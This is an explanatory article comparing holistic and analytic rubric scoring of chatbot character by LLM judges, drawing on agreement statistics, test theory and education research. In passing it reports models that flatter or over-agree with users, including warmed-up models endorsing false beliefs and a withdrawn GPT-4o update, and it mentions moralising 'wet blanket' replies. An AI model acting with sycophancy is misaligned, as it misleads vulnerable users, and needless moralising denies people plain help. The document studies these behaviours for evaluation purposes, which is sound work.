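# Holistic and analytic scoring of AI model character by LLM judges

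## What the two scoring methods are and what they are asked to measure

Holistic scoring gives a piece of work one overall mark. Analytic scoring gives it a separate mark on each of several named criteria, which a marker can then combine into a total. Schools and universities have long argued over which to use for essays. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same choice when they score what a model is like to talk to, which is vaguer than the quality of an essay. People who use chatbots regularly form opinions about this, such as "helpful but preachy". Turning such an opinion into a score that another person could reproduce requires a set procedure, and often a second language model does the scoring.

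### Model character and the judges that score it

Model character is the stable pattern of tone, manner, values and conduct that a model shows across conversations. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) uses "personality" in much the same way, to describe the style, tone and character of a model's responses. Neither word has to imply an inner life. *AIs have 'personalities'* (Triantoro, 2026) distinguishes the personality developers design into a system from the one users perceive, and the two can differ. For example, a model designed to be neutral may seem cold to users, and one designed to be helpful may seem to flatter them.

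Another way to measure a model's character is to ask the model about itself. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a framework, based on psychological tests for people, that researchers applied to 18 language models. One of those researchers, Gregory Serapio-García, explained a weakness of plain questionnaires in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. A chatbot can report that it is very agreeable and still behave aggressively when it carries out real tasks. Scoring transcripts avoids this problem because it starts from what the model did.

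An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score the output of another model or a person. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a judge of tone whose prompt contained a scoring rubric, three calibration examples, the exchange to score, and a strict output format with one number per dimension. The judge saw only the user's latest message and the assistant's reply. The researchers withheld the rest of the conversation and the instructions that set the assistant's persona, so that the judge would score the visible reply rather than the intention behind it. That is sensible, but a judge that sees one exchange at a time cannot detect changes in character over a conversation, such as a charming model becoming tiresome after many replies.

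Developers use character scores in at least three places, most plainly in comparing versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an audit of about 4,100 test sessions per model. An investigator model probes the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Ten of these are character traits, including warmth, condescension, intellectual depth and "wet blanket" (a discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone). Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth, fun and the wet-blanket measure. The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, whatever the session was about, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on which scenarios were tested. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. In its June 2026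 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported similarly mixed changes from Sonnet 4.6, with much less sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement) but slightly more wet-blanket behaviour.

A second use is deciding whether to release or withdraw a model. Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. Complaints about the wordy, emoji-heavy style of an experimental version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick partly motivated *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures personality traits so that developers can notice such drift. Developers can also consider people's impressions alongside scores at this stage. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes both a scored audit and a largely qualitative section of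 employees' impressions of the model.

The remaining use is training, in which the model produces replies, a judge scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work that uses rubrics to produce these scores, known as rewards. A judge's errors matter more here than in a comparison chart, because training with a judge that overrates flattery will tend to produce a flattering model.

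### The definitions from education

In education, a rubric is a set of criteria with descriptions of work at each level of quality. A marker using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, while a marker using a holistic rubric considers all the criteria together and gives one score on a single scale. People new to the subject often miss that a holistic rubric still has criteria. The usual advice to teachers is that separate marks show students what to fix, while a single mark is quicker and less tiring to give.

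Chen and colleagues apply these definitions to LLM judges and add a finer-grained type, the "atomic" rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. An atomic rubric is still analytic, but the judge decides only whether each criterion is met, not to what degree. A rubric item is a single criterion, whether graded on a scale or answered yes or no. Names vary between papers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), for instance, calls an item a "trait".

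### One reply, scored four ways

Take a user who writes, late at night, that their employer has promoted a colleague whom they trained, that their manager has always hated them, and that they are about to email their resignation. A chatbot answers: "I hear you, and your feelings are completely valid. Being passed over for a promotion really hurts. It may be best to wait until morning before you send that email. Remember, every setback is a chance to grow! Would you like five tips for coping with disappointment at work?" Call this reply A. (The reply and all the scores below are inventions.)

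When asked for one overall score from 1 to 10, the judge gives a 5. The advice is sound, but the response as a whole reads like a form letter.

When the judge instead scores the reply on five items from 1 to 5, it gives 4 for warmth, 5 for honesty, 4 for respect, 4 for practical help and 3 for how well the tone fits the moment. The mean is 4.0, which converts to 7.75 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the same reply now rates as rather good instead of middling. The overall score may reflect a real flaw that the items miss, because the reply's form-letter quality lowers each of the five scores only slightly. A gestalt signal is valid information of this kind, present in the overall judgement but absent from the item scores. But the judge may just be harsher when it has one number to give, or it may have marked the reply down for the exclamation mark, and a single reply isn't enough to tell which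 explanation is right.

A checklist might have five items: whether the reply acknowledges the user's feelings, does not endorse the claim about the manager, discourages sending the email tonight, avoids lecturing, and offers a useful next step. Reply A passes four of the five and fails on lecturing because of its remark about the chance to grow.

A pairwise comparison requires a second reply, B: "You trained the person who got it. Anyone would be angry. Don't send the email tonight, though. It will still be there in the morning, and so will the option of resigning. What reason did your manager give?" The judge prefers B. This ranks the two replies but doesn't measure how much better B is, and both could be bad. Findeis likens the human version of the method, in which people vote between two anonymous models, to a blind taste test. Voters never have to define "good", and many votes are combined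 into a leaderboard. LLM judges can replace the human voters, but they have their own faults, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt.

An aggregation rule turns the item scores into a single number or verdict, and the choice of rule affects the result. Counting tone twice would lower reply A's mean to 3.8, and a rule that rejects any reply with an item below 4 would reject it. The scales affect the result as well as the weights. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points, in which creativity of content carries 10 points and the printed scale offers only 0 and 10. That near-binary score moves the total by a tenth of its range, while graded criteria move it a point or two at a time.

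### Three choices that look like one

A developer can choose independently how many scores an LLM judge gives, how many model calls produce them, and how detailed the prompt's guidance is. Arguments about "holistic versus analytic" judges often conflate these three choices.

As described in *Prosa* (2026), WildBench's judge receives a whole checklist as guidance and returns a single score from 1 to 10. *Prosa*, a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, also puts its full list of items into one call, but its judge returns a yes or no for each item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same LLM judges with one call per criterion and with one call for the whole rubric. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) uses a single call to score warmth, parasocial commitment and the role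 that the assistant claims, with worked examples in the prompt for each band of the scale. By contrast, with the simplest prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), the judge rates how consistent a response is with a speaker's personality profile and the dialogue, from 1 (very inconsistent) to 7 (very consistent).

| Set-up | Scores per reply | Calls per reply | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
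| WildBench, as *Prosa* describes it | One, from 1 to 10 | One | A checklist, for context |
| *Prosa* | One yes/no per item | One | The full list of items |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, per criterion | One per criterion | One per criterion | The text of that criterion |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, whole rubric | One per criterion | One | The whole rubric |
| *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* | Three | One | Worked examples for each band |
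| *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, simplest prompt | One, from 1 to 7 | One | Labels for the ends of the scale |

Joint scoring rates all items in one call, while separate scoring gives each item its own call. Separate calls are usually meant to prevent halo, where a general impression affects scores that should be independent. Another option is to tell the judge in the prompt to score the items independently, though whether it complies has to be tested. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) takes this approach when it has a judge rate people's metaphors about AI for warmth and valence together.

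An experiment that compares one vague overall question with ten detailed items, each scored in its own call, changes three things at once: the number of questions, their level of detail, and the number of calls. If the ten items do better, the reason may be the added detail rather than the separate scoring.

Papers use the word "holistic" in two senses. In *Prosa*, a holistic judge returns one overall score. For Rao and Callison-Burch, a holistic judge reads the entire rubric at once but still returns a verdict on every criterion, which in education is called analytic scoring. Chen and colleagues' survey classifies G-Eval, an early LLM judge, as analytic in one place and uses it to illustrate the limits of holistic scoring in another. The education sense is safer to use. In that sense, a score is holistic if the judge returns a single verdict, however much guidance it was given.

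### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters, runs or occasions. Validity is how well a score measures what its users want it to measure.

Suppose the chatbot had told the user, in very kind words, that their manager clearly does hate them and that resigning tonight would be brave. A judge scores this reply for character ten times and returns a 9 every time. The score is perfectly reliable across runs, but it is wrong if it is meant to show how well the model treats people in distress. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed upset or vulnerable. A character score that mostly tracked warmth would have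 risen even as the models became more likely to endorse false beliefs.

Repeatability across runs is also easy to achieve. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* ran its judge at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A judge run this way will give much the same score to the same reply whether or not the score makes sense. Checking validity requires a comparison with something outside the judge, in practice people's ratings, and these checks vary a good deal in strength. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* compared its judge with the average of five human raters. *LLMs as Oracles* compared its judges with one psychology student's labels on 100 of 507 metaphors. Averaging over five people smooths out individual severity (a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others), which remains in one student's labels.

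### How to read the agreement statistics

Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different results on the same data. For example, a human might score five replies 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while an LLM judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The judge ranks the replies in the same order as the human but scores each one two points lower.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
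| Correlation | Whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | Whether the two put pairs of replies in the same order | 1.00 |
| Kappa | How often the scores match exactly, beyond chance | −0.14 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The same, with large misses counting for more than small ones | 0.50 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | The share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies | 0.56 |

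Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores severity. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. Five replies make ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs the two raters order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by ten. If the judge had swapped one neighbouring pair, tau would be (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Coarse scales complicate the calculation because a yes/no item leaves most pairs tied, and versions of tau treat ties differently.

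Kappa corrects for luck. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would give. If two judges each answer yes to an item 90% of the time, chance alone has them agreeing on 82% of replies, so an impressive-looking 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch provide a good reason to care. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, a rule that ignored the reply and always gave the same rating matched 60% of the human labels. The three main LLM judges managed between 39% and 55%. Kappa gives the constant rule exactly zero.

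In weighted kappa, which suits graded scales, a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between pairs of automated judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. On all seven graded datasets, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. This pattern is consistent with scores that are reliable but of doubtful validity, although Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels, or a severity that all the judges share, could also produce it. The data are essays, answers and dialogues, so the result is a reason for caution about character scores but does not measure their reliability or validity.

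The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that is due to differences between the things scored, rather than to raters and error. One form of it ignores consistent differences in severity between raters and would give 1.00 in the example above. The right form depends on how the scores will be used, so it matters which one a paper reports. A judge that is equally harsh to both versions of a model is acceptable for a developer who only wants to know whether the new one is warmer than the old, but not for a developer whose rule is "no release below 7".

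### The question

Suppose a developer knew the considered opinion that a large panel of people had formed of each model after weeks of using it. If the overall score still predicts the panel's opinion among models with identical scores on every item, splitting the overall impression into items has lost valid information. Otherwise, the items have captured everything useful in the overall score.

The total from separate items may predict T better than an overall score even if splitting the judgment loses something, because random error weakens a score's correlation with T. As a rule of thumb from test theory, a score's correlation with T equals the correlation it would have without random error, multiplied by the square root of its reliability. Suppose an overall score would correlate 0.8 with T without random error, but its reliability is only 0.5. Its actual correlation is then 0.57. If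 the total from separate items would correlate only 0.7 without random error, because of what was lost in the splitting, but its reliability is 0.8, its actual correlation is higher, at 0.63.

Now suppose each judge scores four times and we average the results. By the standard formula for averaged scores, the overall score's reliability rises to 0.80 and its correlation to 0.72, while the separate scores reach 0.94 and 0.68. The overall score now has the higher correlation because averaging reduces random error but can't restore information that the separate scores miss. These numbers are made up, and different ones could change which method does better. We therefore need to ask whether splitting the overall impression loses valid information, and whether any gain in reliability outweighs that loss at the number of runs a developer can afford.

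The averaging argument depends on errors differing from one score to the next, which is doubtful for LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong verdicts in which Jev, a classifier-like scoring model, was most confident. LLM judges from three other companies gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if their errors were independent.

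## The case for scoring separate items

A judge that gives a reply one overall score has to decide which qualities matter, how much each matters, and how well the reply does on each. Two judges can find the same strengths and faults in a reply and still score it differently because they weigh them differently. In analytic scoring, the developer chooses the qualities and how to combine their scores in advance, so the judge only answers questions about each quality.

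### What narrower questions are meant to fix

*Prosa*, the benchmark of Brazilian chats, tested whether this makes judges agree. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) ranked the same 16 models on the same 1,000 conversations. When each judge gave one score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. The Gemini judge ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first. When the judges instead answered yes or no to about 13 items per conversation, the two that differed most gave 14 models the same rank, and all 16 once the developers had filtered out bad items.

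The 14 is the fairer figure, because the filtering relied on the same three judges and the same 16 models. The improvement from 7 is also smaller than it seems, because the holistic rankings already had an average rank correlation of 0.986, so most of the disagreements were swaps between close neighbours. Nobody compared the rankings with people's opinions, so the three judges may agree on an order that users would reject.

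A second advantage is that people can check the verdicts. If a judge gives the form-letter reply about the missed promotion a 5 overall, a developer has nothing definite to dispute. If the judge fails it for lecturing, the developer can look at the line about every setback being a chance to grow and decide whether that is a lecture. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit built around this kind of checking. The toolkit calls the judge once per item and requires a short reason with every verdict. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess an item, which would help when scoring character, since a request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals little about a model's humility. But the paper warns that a model's explanation is a rationalisation after the fact, so an auditor should check the verdict against the reply itself.

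Item scores can also expose faults in the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. Its total scores ranked the conversations well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but on the item about length it caught 70% of the overly brief replies and only 14% of the overly long ones. A developer who saw only the total would not have known that the judge missed most cases of wordiness, one of the faults people complained of in Llama-4-Maverick.

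With separate items, developers can also see which traits changed. Anthropic could report that Mythos 5.1 had lost warmth and fun, whereas a single character score would have shown only a decline. Rao and Callison-Burch used item results to improve a model's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge scored the reviews on ten yes/no items. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews averaged 0.47 out of 1. Another model then rewrote the instruction after reading which items the reviews had failed, and the average rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 achieved with an expert's instruction. The same rubric was used for feedback and scoring, so some of the gain may reflect an instruction tailored to the rubric. When a different judge model scored fresh reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74. The experiment also didn't test rewriting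 the instruction from an overall score alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having separate items.

The last claim is that a weaker judge can answer a small question well even if it would do poorly at weighing everything at once. In *Prosa*, Gemini 3 Flash produced the same final ranking as the most expensive judge, at about $2.10 per model tested. But some judges are too weak even for single items. On the synthetic conversations, with one item per call, average kappa with the reference labels was 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano, and about zero, or no better than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B. Cheap judges can also be more or less strict than expensive ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score three AI research systems on 931 yes/no items, both ranked the systems in the same order, but OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.77 with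 Gemini 3 Flash.

### How a pipeline writes, filters and scores its items

These advantages depend on good items, and a language model's first attempt at writing them is often poor. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o as a judge on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time. With items a model had written from the question alone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 42.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

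Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, builds a new rubric for each prompt:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first set of pass/fail items. Its instructions tell it to test one thing per item and to avoid vague words such as "good".
2. A judge checks each item against the samples. If more than two of the eight answers pass, the item is too coarse to separate good answers from one another, and the model writes two finer ones.
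3. Filters remove any item that contradicts or largely repeats another. They also remove items that favour an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
4. A weighting step stops items that tend to pass and fail together from counting several times over. The weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the item scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.
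5. The judge answers yes or no to each item separately, and the answer with the higher weighted total wins.

On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 items to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%. Most of those questions test correctness, which is quite different from character. The other test was closer to character because it used about 10,200 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had voted for the one they preferred. On that test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7% with the full procedure. When a model wrote the items after seeing sample answers, but they weren't split or filtered, accuracy was 64.7%, slightly lower than with no rubric.

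Splitting can also go too far. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a sales email that is as short as possible. The first seven items include a limit of 100 words. The final thirty drop the limit and reward an analogy, a metaphor, case studies, industry statistics and an account of the technical methods, among much else. One item still rewards brevity, but no email could pass the other 29 and be brief. Shen and colleagues recognise the danger of over-decomposition and rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to contain it, but these failed to do so in this example.

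*Prosa* uses the item-writing prompt from Shen and colleagues but omits the splitting step. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 items after reading three strong answers to each conversation. The developers then dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, items that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and items whose verdict changed across three identical runs at temperature zero. This removed 4,512 items (about 35%) and widened the average gap between neighbouring models from 2.22 points to 3.26.

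Filters like these suit a leaderboard better than a test of character. An item such as "does not mock the user" can't help rank models if they all pass it, but a developer deciding on a release would want to keep it in case the next version fails. The rule against items that favour weaker models assumes that a more capable model is better in every respect, but it may well be more condescending. Shen and colleagues accept that their version of the rule can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or an honest admission of uncertainty, and they recommend switching it off or adjusting it there. Much of what people mean by character falls under that exception, so someone would have to decide for each trait whether more or less of it is better.

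### What adding up rough items does for reliability

The statistical argument for items rests on the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gives the benefit of averaging repeated runs. Suppose each item score is the sum of a true part, the same for every item, and an error. Scale the scores so that each has a variance of 1. If an item's reliability is $r$, its true part has variance $r$ and its error has variance $1-r$. Now add up $k$ items. The true parts rise and fall together, so their sum has variance $k^2r$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has variance of only $k(1-r)$. The reliability of the total is the true share of its variance:

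$$\frac{k^2r}{k^2r+k(1-r)}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For ten items with a reliability of 0.4, this gives

$$\frac{10\times0.4}{1+9\times0.4}=\frac{4}{4.6}=0.87$$

A reliability of 0.4 is poor. An item's correlation with the quality it measures can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, which is 0.63 here. The total of ten such items can reach 0.93, so a developer doesn't need any one item to be very reliable.

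The formula assumes parallel items, meaning that each measures the same quality equally well. Ten questions about warmth might come close. In a mixed set covering warmth, honesty and humour, the items measure different qualities, so the "true part" is only whatever those traits have in common.

Above all, the errors must be independent. One judge can make the same mistake on several items, even if the criteria are mutually independent, as Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric requires. Shen and colleagues' analysis of wrong verdicts corrects for this by counting $m$ equally good items whose errors correlate at $\rho$ as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent items. With a correlation of 0.3, ten items count as only 2.7, and the reliability in the example drops from 0.87 to 0.64.

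Asking one overall question repeatedly would help just as much as scoring separate items if the errors on each run were independent. The case for separate items therefore depends on errors being less correlated across different questions than across repeats of the same one. This is plausible, because a judge that lets an exclamation mark lower its overall score will probably do so on every run, but an exclamation mark has little bearing on whether the reply offers a useful next step.

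### Choosing cues and combining them

Psychologists made a similar case long before language models, using predictions they could check. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared experts' intuition with statistical formulas, for example in predicting how faculty would rate new PhDs. The formulas generally did better. In 1979, Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he had found no study in which intuition beat a formula when both used the same codable information. He attributed this to experts being good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it.

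Einhorn's 1972 study shows the difference within the same people. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features, and then rated overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had survived. The overall ratings had correlations of around zero with survival, some of them in the wrong direction. The coded features did predict survival once a regression combined them, so the doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings failed to reflect. However, the regression had an advantage because it took its weights from the survival times, and the doctors had no such feedback.

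Dawes removed that advantage. The University of Oregon's psychology department had data on 111 graduate students admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 faculty members rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty ratings. Dawes put each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades and a measure of how selective their college was on a common scale and added them up, and the sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings.

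The 0.19 is shakier than it looks. It rests on only 23 of the students, because the committee had changed its rating scale, and a 95% interval for a correlation from so small a sample runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The data also leave out everyone whom the committee rejected, which tends to lower its apparent accuracy. But the same pattern appeared in the other studies that Dawes collected. The numbers are correlations with the true outcome:

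| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 psychologists, 861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (80 Illinois students as judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (41 Oregon students as judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
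| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

The imitating formula estimates the weights a judge seems to use and applies them the same way every time. It beat the judge in every row, which is good evidence that people combine information inconsistently. But Dawes and a colleague also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against, and these did about as well on average as the imitations. So the judges' own weights added little, and most of the benefit came from choosing sensible cues and adding them up consistently.

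Adding cues together works only if a higher value on each cue points towards a better outcome, whatever the values of the other cues. That condition would fail if warmth made an honest model better and a flattering one worse.

### When there is no outcome to predict

Formulas that predict grades or survival times can be checked against the actual outcomes. A developer scoring character often has no comparable outcome to check against, so it isn't obvious that the findings transfer.

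The Oregon study comes closer than the others to judging a model's character, because its outcome was a set of overall impressions. On average, between five and six faculty members rated each student after knowing them for a year or more, much as a panel might rate a model after weeks of use. A developer who collected such panel ratings could test whether an overall LLM score or a plain sum of items predicts them better. Fitting the item weights to the ratings would be harder. Dawes wrote that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per cue to beat equal ones, so a rubric with 20 items would need panel ratings of at least 300 models. No developer has that many, so equal weights would be the safer choice.

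Test scores, grades and college selectivity came from separate sources, so a mistake in one was unlikely to appear in another. With character, one LLM judge reads one reply and supplies every item score. Einhorn's doctors also scored every feature themselves, and their scores still predicted survival, which is encouraging. But they were coding what they could see under a microscope, and scoring an item like "condescension" depends more on the judge's interpretation.

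Dawes also recommended adding up cues when nobody can measure the outcome, and gave an example from Denver. In the 1970s the city's police wanted a new type of bullet, and both sides of the dispute brought in ballistics experts to defend or attack particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The three criteria they settled on were stopping a person from shooting back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria, and Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The city accepted the resulting choice, which scored better than the existing bullet on all three.

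This is probably the best argument for itemising character when there is no outcome. What a model should be like is a question of values, for the developer and the public. How condescending a given reply is comes closer to a question of fact, and an LLM judge can rate that without also having to settle the values. A single overall score mixes the two questions. However, the Denver case doesn't show that the sum was correct. All but eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. The achievement in Denver was getting people to agree on the procedure, and a developer could get the same agreement on a rubric that leaves out something users care about.

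Two later studies didn't check ratings against an outcome. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to adopt separate ratings for research proposals, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore had people at conventions rate talks, either with one overall rating or with one rating on each of five criteria. Raters agreed more when they gave separate ratings in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. These results transfer most directly to character because they measure only whether raters agree, but that also makes them weaker evidence. Combining five ratings cancels some error, as the Spearman-Brown formula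 predicts, so agreement can rise even if nobody has understood the talk any better.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had participants rate colleges both overall and on separate items, and also choose between them in pairs. A developer could use the same check. With 10 colleges, the ranking from separate ratings matched people's own pairwise choices better than the ranking from overall ratings. With 60 colleges, that advantage disappeared. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings. One possible reason, which the researchers tested in a further experiment with job applicants, is that overall ratings make it easier to let in appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Consistent with this, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts about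 an applicant. A character judge might need to ignore a reply's length or emoji, unless those are part of the character that users are reacting to.

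## The case for one overall judgement

Arkes and colleagues suspected that people like overall ratings because these leave room for appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Defenders of overall ratings value the same freedom because it also lets a marker give weight to something important that nobody thought to list. The benefit depends on how often lists miss something important, and the defenders think they nearly always do.

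### What a list fixed in advance leaves out

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) gave the problem its name. In notes for a keynote lecture, Sadler compares analytic marking, which uses preset criteria, with making an overall judgement first and explaining it afterwards. Sadler says that analytic marking dominates many areas of education but has weak theoretical backing, and therefore often produces unsound judgements.

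Criteria are indeterminate when they don't settle the mark. For the form-letter reply about the missed promotion, a developer could just as reasonably have added originality to its five items, which would have lowered the average. Judges can also interpret the same item differently. One may find "I hear you, and your feelings are completely valid" warm, while another finds it a stock phrase. And the items overlap, so a judge who finds the exclamation mark patronising has to decide whether to take off a point for respect, for tone, or for both.

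A judge who worked in Sadler's order would first decide that the reply was mediocre and then look for the reason, which is that it reads like a form letter. The judge would not have had that criterion before reading the reply. But people and language models can find reasons for almost any verdict they have already reached, so the reasons given may not explain the verdict.

A researcher can count what a typical list of criteria leaves out. Broad (2003) did so in *Textual Criteria*, a chapter of *What We Really Value*, for the first-year English programme at a university the book calls City University. Instructors there met to decide whether students' essays and portfolios should pass. Broad coded 27 transcripts of their meetings and of interviews, and found 89 kinds of criteria. Of these, 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned its context, such as whether a pass would benefit the student, and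 21 were other factors, such as relations among the evaluators. By comparison, the scoring guide for an Illinois state writing test had five categories: focus, support, organisation, conventions and integration.

Many of the qualities on Broad's long list could apply to a chatbot as well as a student. They include sincerity, humour, authority, the writer's attitude, and a group labelled "Empty/Hollow/Clichéd". The list also includes a "Mystery Criterion", which Broad found in 39 passages. Some of the qualities could count for or against an essay. Some readers found the raw emotion of one sample essay courageous and honest, while others felt uncomfortable and thought the writer had lost control.

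However, the transcripts show a problem with overall judgement. The instructors had to give one verdict, pass or fail, and they discussed mechanics, such as grammar and spelling, more than anything else. Mechanics took up 1,571 lines of transcript, against 731 for the most discussed quality, which was whether the essay had any significance. The programme's documents did not put mechanics first. One instructor, Rhonda, suggested that errors were safer to talk about because people could point to them. An essay that readers found significant and powerful failed because of its errors, and another that some called "vapid, clichéd, and hollow" passed because it was clean. An overall verdict can therefore draw on 89 considerations and still be decided by the one that is easiest to defend to colleagues.

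In the book, Broad proposes that each writing programme record and analyse its markers' discussions to find out what they value, but doesn't conclude that markers should do without criteria. A developer could do the same with testers who disagree about which of two models is better company. The result would be a longer rubric that reflects more accurately what the testers value, rather than a reason to give up on rubrics.

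A test that leaves out part of what it should measure suffers from construct underrepresentation, a term associated with the psychologist Samuel Messick. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a score also reflects things it shouldn't. A short rubric is more prone to the first fault and an overall mark to the second. City University's markers, for instance, gave weight to how much a student had revised, although the portfolios held no direct evidence of revision and administrators had urged them to judge only the text. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* also extended validity to the social consequences of using a score. On that view, an omission that does little harm in a comparison chart could be serious in training. If a judge's item scores are the reward and no item covers humour, the model isn't rewarded for keeping it.

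### Knowing a face without being able to describe it

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to think that some of what people respond to can't be put on a list, however long. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with things that we "know but cannot tell". People recognise moods in a face but can say only vaguely what signs they go by. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, from photographs, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

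Polanyi argues that we know the parts of such a thing by relying on them while we attend to the whole. A tester who finds a chatbot condescending attends to the condescension while relying on the unasked-for definition, the "Great question!" and the slightly too simple vocabulary, perhaps without noticing any of them. If attention shifts to a part, that part stops working as a clue. Polanyi suggests that if we repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, its meaning fades. If this holds for character, a tester who goes through thirty items one at a time may lose sight of the character the items were supposed to describe.

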